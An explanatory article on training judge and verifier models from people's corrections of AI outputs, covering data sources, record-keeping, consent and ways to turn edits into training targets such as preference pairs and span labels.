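# Training Judge Models on Human Corrections of AI Outputs

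## What is a judge model, and what can a human correction teach it?

A judge model is trained to read a task and another model's output, then assess how good or correct the output is. The model being assessed is called the generator. Both are typically large language models, which produce text or code from a written request. A judge learns from outputs that somebody has already labeled good or bad, but good labels are expensive. The corrections people make in the course of using AI at work are a possible substitute. A correction is a change that a person makes or asks for because an AI output was not good enough, as when an accountant fixes a wrong figure in a drafted report or a programmer rewrites half a function before accepting it. Together, the flawed and corrected versions contain a good deal of information about what was wrong, and a developer can try to train a judge on them.

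### Kinds of judge and their uses

The names for judges overlap, and researchers use them loosely. A verifier checks whether an output is correct or acceptable. A reward model gives a numerical score. A critic identifies or explains faults in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models from human judgements, describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer adds a small layer to a language model to turn its internal state into a single number, then trains the model on pairs of outputs of which a person preferred one. A developer can also skip the training and give a general-purpose language model grading instructions. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and it is the obvious baseline for a purpose-trained judge to beat.

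A company can use a judge in several ways. It can discard every output that scores below some threshold. It can have the generator produce n outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n selection. It can use the score as the reward when training the generator, which pushes the generator towards outputs the judge rates highly. Or it can leave every decision to a person and use the judge only to warn that person where to look. The effect of a judge's mistake depends on the use. A false warning takes up a minute or two of a reviewer's time, but a mistakenly high reward can teach the generator to repeat whatever earned it.

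Current work on verifiers began with school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) briefly trained a generator on 7,500 grade-school problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned from those labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, the generator again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was trained in the ordinary way and had no verifier.

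The same experiments exposed weaknesses that later judges might share. The verifier didn't help when it was trained on few problems. Some solutions reached the right number by bad reasoning and were still labeled correct. Selection improved as the pool grew to 400 solutions per problem, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the argument. A verifier that gave a running estimate after every token (a word or piece of a word) ended up performing better than one that scored only the finished solution.

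Those roughly 750,000 labels came from an answer key. Quarterly reports and client emails don't have one, so judges for that kind of work need labels from people. Later judges also produced more than a score. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) introduced models that describe what is wrong with a summary, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) did the same for code.

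### Why checking has become the bottleneck

Code is also where the shortage of human checking is easiest to measure, because software companies log every review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI argue that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

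The company hit its target in the tenth month, when, by its own labeling, about 90% of pull requests were attributed to AI. Total volume was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

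Merge rates barely moved and developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim more than that, since neither measure detects hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the speed of its shift is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

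The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, but the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with comments rose by roughly two thirds. That leaves more human feedback that could be used to train judges. Automated reviewers now cover much of what people don't comment on, and researchers have only begun to evaluate how accurate those reviewers are.

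Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a review model checks every internal pull request at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. This suggests that developers find the model useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the model misses, because developers can't react to a warning that never appeared.

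### What a rating, a comparison and a correction each reveal

Suppose a company's revenue last quarter was $4.1m. An AI drafts a line for this quarter's report: "Revenue rose 12% to $4.8m, driven by strong demand." The person responsible for the report changes it to "Revenue increased 12% to $4.6m, mainly because of a price rise."

Suppose the person had only rated the draft sentence, giving it 4 out of 10. That rating would give a judge model evidence that the sentence is poor, but not why. The figure in the sentence or the explanation might be wrong, or the person may just dislike the style. Another reader might also have given the same sentence a 6.

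Suppose instead that the person had compared the draft with a second one, "Revenue went up to $4.8m on higher demand", and preferred the first. People find comparisons easier to make than ratings, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) say in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are also less biased and more consistent, but that each label gives little information. Here, both drafts contain the same wrong figure, and the preference doesn't reveal it. The standard way of training on comparisons makes this worse because, as Lambert points out, only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 3 and 1 fit the person's choice as well as scores of 103 and 101. So a judge trained purely on comparisons can learn to rank drafts without learning how good a draft must be to be acceptable.

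The correction shows where the trouble is and what the person would accept in its place. It contains three changes:

- "$4.8m" became "$4.6m". This fixes an error that anyone can confirm, since $4.1m plus 12% is $4.59m.
- "Driven by strong demand" became "mainly because of a price rise". The AI had no support for its explanation, and the person replaced it.
- "Rose" became "increased". Nothing was wrong with "rose"; this is taste.

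A rough count illustrates how much more information a correction can carry than a choice between two drafts. The choice gives one yes-or-no answer. The AI's sentence has nine words (counting each figure as a word), and the correction shows whether the person kept each one, so it gives up to nine yes-or-no answers, without counting the replacement wording. Nine is an upper limit because the answers aren't independent. For example, nobody would change "strong" and keep the rest of a false explanation.

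The stored text doesn't show which of the three changes fix errors and which are matters of style. Changing "rose" to "increased" looks just like correcting a false figure, and a judge that treats every altered word as a fault will learn that "rose" is a mistake. The size of an edit doesn't show how serious the error was either, since the worst of the three was fixed by changing a single digit. The corrected version may still not be good. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), a study that trains the generator rather than a judge, allows for users who improve a response only partly and leave it far from the best answer. It is therefore safe to assume only that a correction is better than the original, and several training targets are possible depending on how much more one assumes.

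*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) formally defines a correction as a change that makes a behaviour better than before. In its notation, a rating assigns one behaviour ξ a number from 1 to 10, a comparison assigns two behaviours one of the signs ≻, ≺ or =, and a correction supplies a change Δξ such that ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone comparing two drafts chooses between them, while someone correcting a draft chooses from all the versions they could have written instead. A correction can therefore carry more information, because it is chosen from a larger set.

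The direct evidence on whether this extra information makes better judges comes from simulated control tasks, which are very different from office prose. Metz and colleagues trained reward models on six kinds of feedback across ten environments, such as walking robots and motorway driving, with a program standing in for the human. No kind of feedback was best in every environment. Reward models trained on corrections tracked the true reward less closely than those trained on ratings or comparisons, apparently because the corrections came from an expert controller's behaviour while the other labels came directly from the true reward. However, close tracking only weakly predicted how well an agent performed after training on the reward model. The simulated corrections also replaced a whole stretch of behaviour, whereas human edits are attractive because they make a small change to an otherwise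 good output.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), however, proves that comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions strictly more than corrections do. The proof concerns everything each form of feedback could ever reveal, not what one label reveals. The advantage comes entirely from letting comparisons rank any two behaviours, while corrections only pair behaviours with the same starting point. Comparisons of language-model outputs normally pair two answers to the same request, so most of the advantage would disappear. I think one limitation still applies, which is that a correction shows how to improve one draft but not how that draft ranks against work on other tasks.

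### Precision, recall and AUC

Three measures of a judge's accuracy come up again and again in this literature. Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are faulty, and a judge flags 25 of the 100 as faulty. Of those 25, 15 really are. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real faults that the judge catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. (Some studies count good outputs instead of faulty ones, which changes both numbers, so it pays to check.)

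A stricter threshold trades recall for precision. If the judge flags only the 10 outputs it scores worst, and 9 of them are faulty, precision rises to 90% and recall drops to 45%. OpenAI's code critic has a setting for how aggressively it looks for problems. A more aggressive search finds more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. A team that wants a last filter before publication will probably tolerate more false alarms than a team whose reviewers already ignore half the warnings.

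AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the judge scores a random good output above a random bad one. Suppose three good outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six good–bad pairs. The judge orders every pair correctly except the good output at 0.4 and the bad one at 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

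AUC doesn't depend on how common faults are, so it can't show how a judge's precision falls as generators improve. The judge in the earlier example caught 15 of 20 faults and wrongly flagged 10 of 80 good outputs, which gave it a precision of 60%. If a better generator produced only 20 faults among 820 outputs, the same judge would still catch 15 of them, but at the same error rate it would wrongly flag 100 of the 800 good outputs. Its precision would fall to 13%, while its recall and AUC would stay the same. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare complications, and *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* pairs AUC with a second measure that does depend on how common the condition is. A judge's AUC is of little use to the person who has to read its warnings unless the share of faulty outputs is reported with it.

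## Where do corrections come from, and what has to be recorded?

A correction can only train a judge if somebody keeps both the AI's original output and the corrected version. When the accountant in the earlier example changes $4.8m to $4.6m and saves the file, the AI's figure is normally overwritten. Whether a developer can recover it depends on where the accountant made the change and what the software stored then.

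### Edits to a draft

Developers have the most control over edits they pay for. A developer can hire accountants to repair a batch of AI-drafted reports and ask them for the original and corrected versions, a reason for each change and the time it took. The developer can get as many corrections as it can afford. But the hired accountants don't have to send the reports to anyone, and they may not know things about the company that a real user would. The batch also gives little evidence of how often each error turns up in ordinary work, because the developer chose which drafts went into it.

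An edit that a user makes before sending or saving a draft comes from someone with a stake in the result, and it costs the developer almost nothing to collect. Software can record the edit by comparing the draft with the final version, but the comparison doesn't show why the user changed a sentence or whether they read the sentences they left alone. The software also misses any edits the user makes after pasting the text into another program.

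Public counts of such edits in office documents are hard to find, but code gives a rough idea. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit (a saved set of changes). People deleted 29.8%, the agents replaced 8.1% themselves, typically after the user had objected, and people directly overwrote the remaining 3% or so. Before-and-after pairs like the one in the revenue example were therefore about a tenth as common as plain deletions. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted passages didn't reappear in the commit in any form, which suggests that developers had mostly dropped the code rather than moved it.

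### Requests for a fix

Chat users usually ask for a fix instead of making it themselves. The log then contains the flawed reply, the complaint and the next attempt, but often no sign of whether the user was happy with that attempt.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports an early count of user feedback in conversations with models. One author read 300 multi-turn conversations from a public collection, removed the non-English and offensive ones, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223, or about a third. Those 77 conversations contained 101 pieces of feedback. In 37 of these, the user only repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. In 18, the user told the model that it was wrong and gave information about the error or how to fix it, so at most 8% of the 223 conversations contained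 an explicit correction.

More recent counts vary a lot. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear view of the previous reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those turns. However, about two thirds of the conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so that rate is too high for chats in general. The 17% is probably a better estimate of how often an ordinary follow-up message contains a complaint.

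Few people use the feedback buttons that products provide. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found negative sentiment in about 7% of user turns in a chat tool for developers, while users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6%. A company that relies on the buttons would miss most of the complaints its users type.

Objections are far more common when an agent is changing the user's code. In the SWE-chat sessions that used Claude Code, users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A language model assigned the pushback labels. The users were early adopters who had installed a logging tool, so other workplaces may see different rates.

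Even then, the log rarely shows whether the problem was resolved. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 16,118 episodes of developer pushback from 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. Most episodes would therefore give a judge a flawed output and a complaint, but no repaired version that the developer clearly accepted.

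OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully in the preceding six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. Some interventions may have been new information or a change of mind rather than corrections. But because all these tasks count as successes, a dataset that stored only the outcome would credit the agent even when a person had corrected its work partway through.

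### Later rewrites, review comments and overruled judges

Code also gets corrected after delivery. Version control keeps each committed version and records who changed it, but not whether the old code was faulty or the requirements had changed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that within 14 days of merging, developers had modified 8.3% of lines from human-supervised agents, 12.0% of lines from the agent Devin and 9.6% of lines written by people. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that changes to agent code and human code had similar purposes. If people's code gets rewritten at about the same rate and for similar reasons, a rewrite is weak evidence that the AI made a mistake.

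A review comment followed by a change is better evidence, because the comment usually points to particular lines and often gives a reason. But many pull requests have no review comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found none on 50.2% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of people's. Among 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found comments on only 1,501, or 22%. Automated agents also do a substantial part of the reviewing, according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), so a developer who wants human corrections has to filter out the agents' comments.

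Finally, once a judge is in use, people can overrule it by dismissing its warning or rejecting an output it passed. These reversals show where the judge is wrong, but only among the outputs people check. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, reviewers who check only the flagged ones can reverse the judge's 10 false alarms but won't find the 5 faults it missed.

How often reversals occur depends on the judge and on how much of its work people check, and they are easy to miscount. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers were more likely to act on review comments that were short or contained a lot of code, possibly because they could copy the fix. An ignored warning may therefore have been correct but tedious to deal with. Asking the reviewer to mark a warning as wrong is safer than counting an ignored warning as a disagreement.

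### When the user just gives up

Someone who gets a useless answer may close the window and write the text themselves. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found some failure in 62,557. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were clearly visible. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation.

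The invisible share is high partly because users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, leaving no later message in which they could have complained. The share falls to 50% among conversations with several turns, which is still a large share of failures to lose. The ChatGPT replies also date from 2023 and 2024, and Potts and Sudhof found far fewer failures when they had newer models answer a sample of the same requests.

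People who are more fluent with AI are more likely to complain when it fails. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent ones. A judge trained on corrections will therefore learn mostly from fluent users' complaints.

Abandoned work can also be missing from the data. SWE-chat receives a session's log only if the developer commits it, so it probably misses many sessions in which the developer discarded everything. The sessions it captured had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20% of all sessions were missing because they had been abandoned, and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

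A product can at least record that an output was never sent, saved or copied. Developers can use these records to choose which outputs to show to a paid reviewer, but the records aren't corrections, since the user may have been interrupted or found the answer elsewhere.

### The fields of a correction record

The table lists what a record should hold and what a developer loses when a field is missing.

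| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Task | The judge can't tell a short answer from an incomplete one. |
| Sources and tool results the AI saw | The judge gets the change from $4.8m to $4.6m, but not the $4.1m that proves the first figure wrong. |
| Model version | The developer can't tell whether the current model still makes this mistake. |
| Exact output | If the software saves the draft after editing has begun, some errors are already gone. |
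| Final version | The judge can learn that something was wrong, but not what the user would have accepted. |
| Editor | Another AI's rewrite passes for a person's judgement. |
| Time spent | Twenty minutes of checking looks the same as a glance. |
| Reason for the change | Replacing "rose" with "increased" looks like fixing an error. |

The material that the AI worked from has to be recorded too, because some corrections can't be understood without it. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), 6.5% of review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the proposed change. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", which makes no sense to a judge that can't see that the function exists. Missing context also produces false complaints. When Tang and colleagues had a language model extract failures from session logs, it sometimes blamed the agent based on files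 or tool results that the log didn't contain. This was one of two recurring errors that led them to add a second check, which removed 46% of the extracted episodes.

Large collections often lack some of these fields. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 635,886 agent sessions, including failed ones, from public GitHub projects. The model's name is missing for 25.3% of the sessions, and the instruction files and comment threads that prompted a session are often missing too. The collection also leaves out commits, which makes it hard to reconstruct what developers finally kept.

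Time is hard to measure well. SWE-chat's session times exclude idle periods longer than two minutes, but a careful developer may have been reading the output during those periods.

The reason for a change matters most when the user's taste or circumstances are behind it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a mistake in the recipe. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, use this example and had a language model sort real complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% did. (A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the model's decisions.)

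The same study shows why the user's own words are worth keeping. The researchers planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with and without simulated user feedback. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a larger one fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. For the cases where the larger model fixed the error only with feedback, the researchers asked a strong general-purpose judge to compare its two revisions. The judge preferred the one that fixed the error just 54.6% of the time. Users' complaints seem to contain information that an off-the-shelf judge often misses, which is a good reason to train a judge on those complaints.

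Users won't explain every edit at length, but a product could ask whether the original was wrong, unsupported or just not to their taste. Some people in AI safety have proposed recording much more, with alignment researchers keeping document histories, screen recordings, keystrokes, meetings and spoken commentary so that future models can learn from their work. Document histories take little extra effort and preserve intermediate drafts. Commentary would also capture the reasons for changes, but it slows people down, and many would dislike being recorded. The recordings are mainly meant for training models that do research, but they would also contain many corrections that a judge model could use.

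Each record should also have an identifier so that the developer can add evidence later. For example, a strategy memo that seems sound today may contain a prediction that fails in six months.

### Several people and sessions, one product

Suppose an AI drafts a quarterly report in two sessions. An accountant then fixes a figure, a second AI tool shortens the text, and the finance director cuts a paragraph because the board no longer wants it. Comparing the first draft with the published report would show one large correction with no clear author, most of it unrelated to the AI's mistakes.

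The same thing often happens in code, where one session can contribute to several commits and one commit can draw on several sessions. Baumann and colleagues could match only 47.7% of SWE-chat sessions unambiguously to the code that developers committed, and they calculated their figures for surviving and deleted lines from those sessions alone. To identify who wrote each line, they replayed in order every file change an agent had made and tagged each line as either the agent's or already there. This method can still go wrong when a person and an agent edit the same file at the same time.

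A name on an edit doesn't guarantee human judgement either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that when agents opened pull requests to fix earlier work, agents also wrote an average of 87.4% of the commits added before merging. A person may have requested each of those commits, or an automated test may have triggered it, so the record should include who or what prompted each change as well as who wrote it.

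People's roles can be unclear too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that a developer reviewing code they asked an agent to write is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is just a tool. The simplest remedy is to save a version each time the work passes from one person or system to another and note who had it, so that the finance director's cut stays separate from the accountant's fix.

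### Consent, confidentiality and contracts

A full record can contain a client's accounts, an employee's working habits or a password pasted into a prompt. Researchers have handled this differently. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the public release of their conversations, with identifying details removed. SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to publish their session logs, and only projects whose licences allow redistribution. Before releasing the data, Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove passwords and access keys.

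Richards and colleagues collected sessions that GitHub already displayed publicly, without asking developers to opt in. They cite GitHub's acceptable use policies, which they read as allowing any method of obtaining public data. For each user they kept only the login name, ID number and account creation date. Collecting public sessions without opt-in avoids the bias towards willing participants, but developers who work in public may not have considered that their sessions could be used to train a judge.

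Neither approach gives a company permission to train on private work. A client who lets an accounting firm process its figures with AI may not have agreed to let the firm keep them as training data, so the firm has to check its contract with the client. It also has to check its agreement with the AI provider, which may restrict the use of outputs to train other models. Permissions differ between clients and can change, so it makes sense to store them with each record. The firm can then find and remove records it is no longer allowed to use.

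Removing confidential material can also remove what a judge needs to learn from. Richards and colleagues note that TraceLab, a collection of developers' sessions, was released without the prompts, the tool inputs or the agents' output, and that a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations published only aggregate numbers. Both protect users well, but neither release could be used to train a judge of the agents' work. Even light redaction can hide an error. If the firm blanks out every figure in the revenue report, nobody can tell from the record that $4.8m was wrong. The firm could keep the figures if it trained the judge inside its own systems and the client agreed.

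## How does a correction become a training target?

To train a judge on a correction record, a developer must turn the record into a question with a correct answer. One record can supply several questions. In the revenue example, last quarter's revenue was $4.1m and the AI's draft read "Revenue rose 12% to $4.8m, driven by strong demand." The accountant changed it to "Revenue increased 12% to $4.6m, mainly because of a price rise." The table shows seven ways to turn this correction into a question.

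| Training target | The revenue correction becomes | Keeps | Discards | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Corrected sentence ranked above the draft | Which version is better | Where the faults are, and whether either version is acceptable | A reward model that ranks outputs |
| Pass or fail | Draft labeled "fail" | Whether the draft was usable | The place, kind and number of faults | A verifier that blocks bad outputs |
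| Span labels | "$4.8m" and five other words marked faulty | Where the changes were | The reasons and the new wording | A judge that highlights passages for a reviewer |
| Editing score | 0.73, where 0 means no edits | How much changed | How serious the faults were | A judge that estimates repair work |
| Written critique | "12% growth on $4.1m gives about $4.6m, not $4.8m" | The reason for a change | Faults that nobody can explain from the record | A critic |
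| Rubric item | "Check each growth rate against the accounts" | What many corrections have in common | One-off faults | A general-purpose model with grading instructions |
| Reward for a verdict | One point for picking the corrected sentence | Which version is better | Whether the judge's reasoning was sound | A judge that reasons in writing first |

### Preference pairs

A preference pair assumes only that the corrected version is better than the original. The training item consists of the task and the accounts (x), the accountant's sentence (y_corrected) and the AI's draft (y_original). The judge scores both sentences, and training adjusts the judge to reduce this loss:

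loss = −log σ(r(x, y_corrected) − r(x, y_original))

Here r(x, y) is the judge's score for output y on task x, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the judge scores the corrected sentence 1.2 and the draft 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person would prefer the corrected sentence is 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17, and the gradient on the scores would be more than twice as large.

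Lambert's *Reward Modeling* derives this loss from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The model gives each item a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns that fraction into σ(r_i − r_j).

Developers normally apply the Bradley–Terry formula to two outputs from the same generator. In a correction, a person wrote or altered one of the two, so it isn't obvious that the formula still fits. Misra and colleagues give a condition under which it does. Suppose users change version A into version B nine times as often as they change B into A. An ideal generator must then be nine times as likely to produce B as A. If the two ratios match like this for every pair of versions, the chance that B is the corrected one depends only on how much editing A and B would each be expected to need, and the formula applies.

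The condition is an assumption about how people edit, and Misra and colleagues' experiments used language models to simulate the users. But it suggests how differences in taste could cancel out. If as many people change "rose" to "increased" as the reverse, a judge trained on all their edits should be indifferent between the two words. The edits won't cancel out at a company whose only editor hates "rose".

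If a person has edited every preferred text and every rejected text is unedited AI output, a judge can reduce its loss by recognising human phrasing, without checking the arithmetic. Adding pairs in which the AI wrote both texts makes this shortcut less useful.

A developer who knows that some corrections matter more than others can subtract a margin m from the score difference before applying σ. With m = 1, the loss in the example rises from 0.37 to 0.80, and the judge has to score the two sentences further apart to reduce it. According to Lambert, Meta used such a margin for its Llama 2 models and dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. For corrections, the margin would have to be based on how serious a person considers the fault, not on the size of the edit.

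### Pass or fail

A pass-or-fail label applies to one output at a time. The judge reads the revenue draft and estimates the probability p that it is acceptable. The label z is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the loss is −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]. If the judge gives the draft a 70% chance of being acceptable and the label is a fail, the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20.

The developer has to decide which edits should make a draft fail. One workable rule is to fail a draft if the correction changed a fact, a figure, a claim or something the task asked for, and to ignore changes of wording. Under this rule, the revenue draft fails on both its figure and its unsupported explanation. If the accountant had changed only "rose", it would have passed. When the record doesn't show why someone made a change, leaving the draft out is safer than guessing.

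Corrections supply many examples of failing outputs, but a judge also needs examples of passing ones. The obvious source is outputs that people used without changing, which Misra and colleagues treat as "empty edits" with an editing cost of zero. Someone may also leave an output unedited because they never read it, so a developer should count it as a pass only if there is some sign that the person read it, such as enough time spent on the page.

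Corrected versions are a risky second source of passes because people often fix only some of the faults. Misra and colleagues trained a generator to imitate the corrected versions of 20,000 summaries, then measured how heavily a simulated user had to edit its new summaries, as a fraction of their length. The figure was 0.54 when the users behind the training data had fixed every problem, but 0.93 when they had fixed only a random subset, compared with 0.94 for an untrained generator. A verifier trained to pass partly corrected summaries would presumably learn to accept the remaining faults too. Corrected versions also bring back the shortcut of recognising human phrasing, so most passes should be AI outputs that somebody read and accepted.

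A single label for a whole output is crude because a forty-page report with one wrong digit gets the same failing label as one with a hundred errors. In the outcome reward models that Lambert describes, training copies the output's label onto every token, so even the word "Revenue" in the revenue draft would be labeled a failure.

### Span labels

Comparing a draft with its corrected version can produce a label for each word of the draft. The method comes from machine translation, where researchers have long trained judges on translators' edits to machine drafts. *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) describes a program that aligns the two texts so that as few words as possible have to change, then marks each word of the draft BAD if the editor deleted or replaced it and OK otherwise.

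| Revenue | rose | 12% | to | $4.8m | driven | by | strong | demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK | BAD | OK | OK | BAD | BAD | BAD | BAD | BAD |

When a draft leaves something out, there is no wrong word to label. Suppose the draft should have mentioned that $0.3m of the revenue was a one-off licence fee, and the accountant added a clause about it at the end. The translation rule handles this by also labelling the gaps between words, including one before the first word and one after the last. A gap is BAD if something has to go there, so the gap after "demand" would be BAD. *OpenKiwi* (2019), a software toolkit for judging translations, adds a third kind of label, which marks words in the source that the translation missed or got wrong. A report checker could similarly mark the line in the accounts that lists the fee, which would be more useful to a reviewer than a marked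 gap.

A developer can add these labels to old records because they can be computed from just the draft and its edited version. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of translations into and out of Indian languages, regenerated published word labels this way and closely matched the originals (a correlation of 0.963).

But a span label marks where the repair was, which isn't always where the error was. Given last quarter's $4.1m, the draft's "12%" and "$4.8m" contradict each other. The accountant changed the total because it was wrong. Had revenue really been $4.8m, the right repair would have been to change "12%" to "17%", and the labels on the two figures would have been swapped. A judge without access to this quarter's accounts can't determine which figure to mark. A developer who recorded the reason for each change should also use it to change the label on "rose" back to OK.

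An AI agent's work divides more naturally into steps, such as running a command or editing a file, than into words. The process reward models that Lambert describes learn from a label at the end of each step, typically 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect. If a programmer stops an agent just after it deletes the wrong file, that deletion gets −1. The earlier steps shouldn't automatically get a 1, since the programmer may not have looked at them.

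### A score from the amount of editing

The same alignment gives a score, which is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected version. The revenue correction replaces "rose" and "$4.8m". It also changes "driven by strong demand" to "mainly because of a price rise", which takes four replacements and two insertions. The corrected sentence has eleven words, so the eight edits give a score of 8/11, or 0.73. Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the AI's output instead, which would give 8/9, or 0.89.

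A judge can learn to predict this number c from the task x and the draft y, using the squared error (f(x, y) − c)² as its loss, where f(x, y) is the judge's prediction. If the judge predicts 0.5 for the revenue draft, the squared error is about 0.05. Unedited outputs can be included with a score of 0, and the judge needs only one version of each text as input.

Changing only the figure or only "rose" would have given a score of 1/9, or 0.11. The score therefore predicts repair time reasonably well but is a poor measure of whether an output is safe to publish.

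Misra and colleagues analyse the squared-error method mathematically but don't test the training that would follow from it. They are wary of trusting such a judge on outputs unlike those it learned from, so their analysis assumes that each output needs the most editing still consistent with the data. This prevents an unfamiliar output from getting a low estimate by luck. They concede that the estimate is impractical to compute in general.

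### Written critiques

A correction contains a fault's repair but often no explanation. A language model can write the missing explanation, and a developer can test it in three steps:

1. The first model reads the accounts, the draft and the accountant's version, then writes a critique of the draft.
2. A second model gets the accounts, the draft and the critique, but not the accountant's version, and revises the draft.
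3. The developer keeps the critique only if the revision fixes the faults that the accountant fixed.

The critique "The sentence is inaccurate and poorly supported" should fail this test because it gives the second model little to go on, while "12% growth on last quarter's $4.1m gives about $4.6m, not $4.8m" should pass. The match doesn't have to be word for word. If the accounts never mention a price rise, a critique based on them can't lead the second model to that explanation, but it can get the claim of "strong demand" removed by pointing out that the accounts don't support it.

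"Change $4.8m to $4.6m" would also pass the test, although it gives no reason. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses critiques to train a generator, addresses a related problem. If the only check is whether the revised answer is correct, critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement can pass. The paper therefore adds a second check on whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

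A capable second model may also fix the error without help. The larger model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' planted-error experiment usually did, so most useless critiques would have passed a test that relied on it. A developer can guard against this by also running the second model without the critique, and keeping the critique only if it makes a difference. Using a weaker second model would also help.

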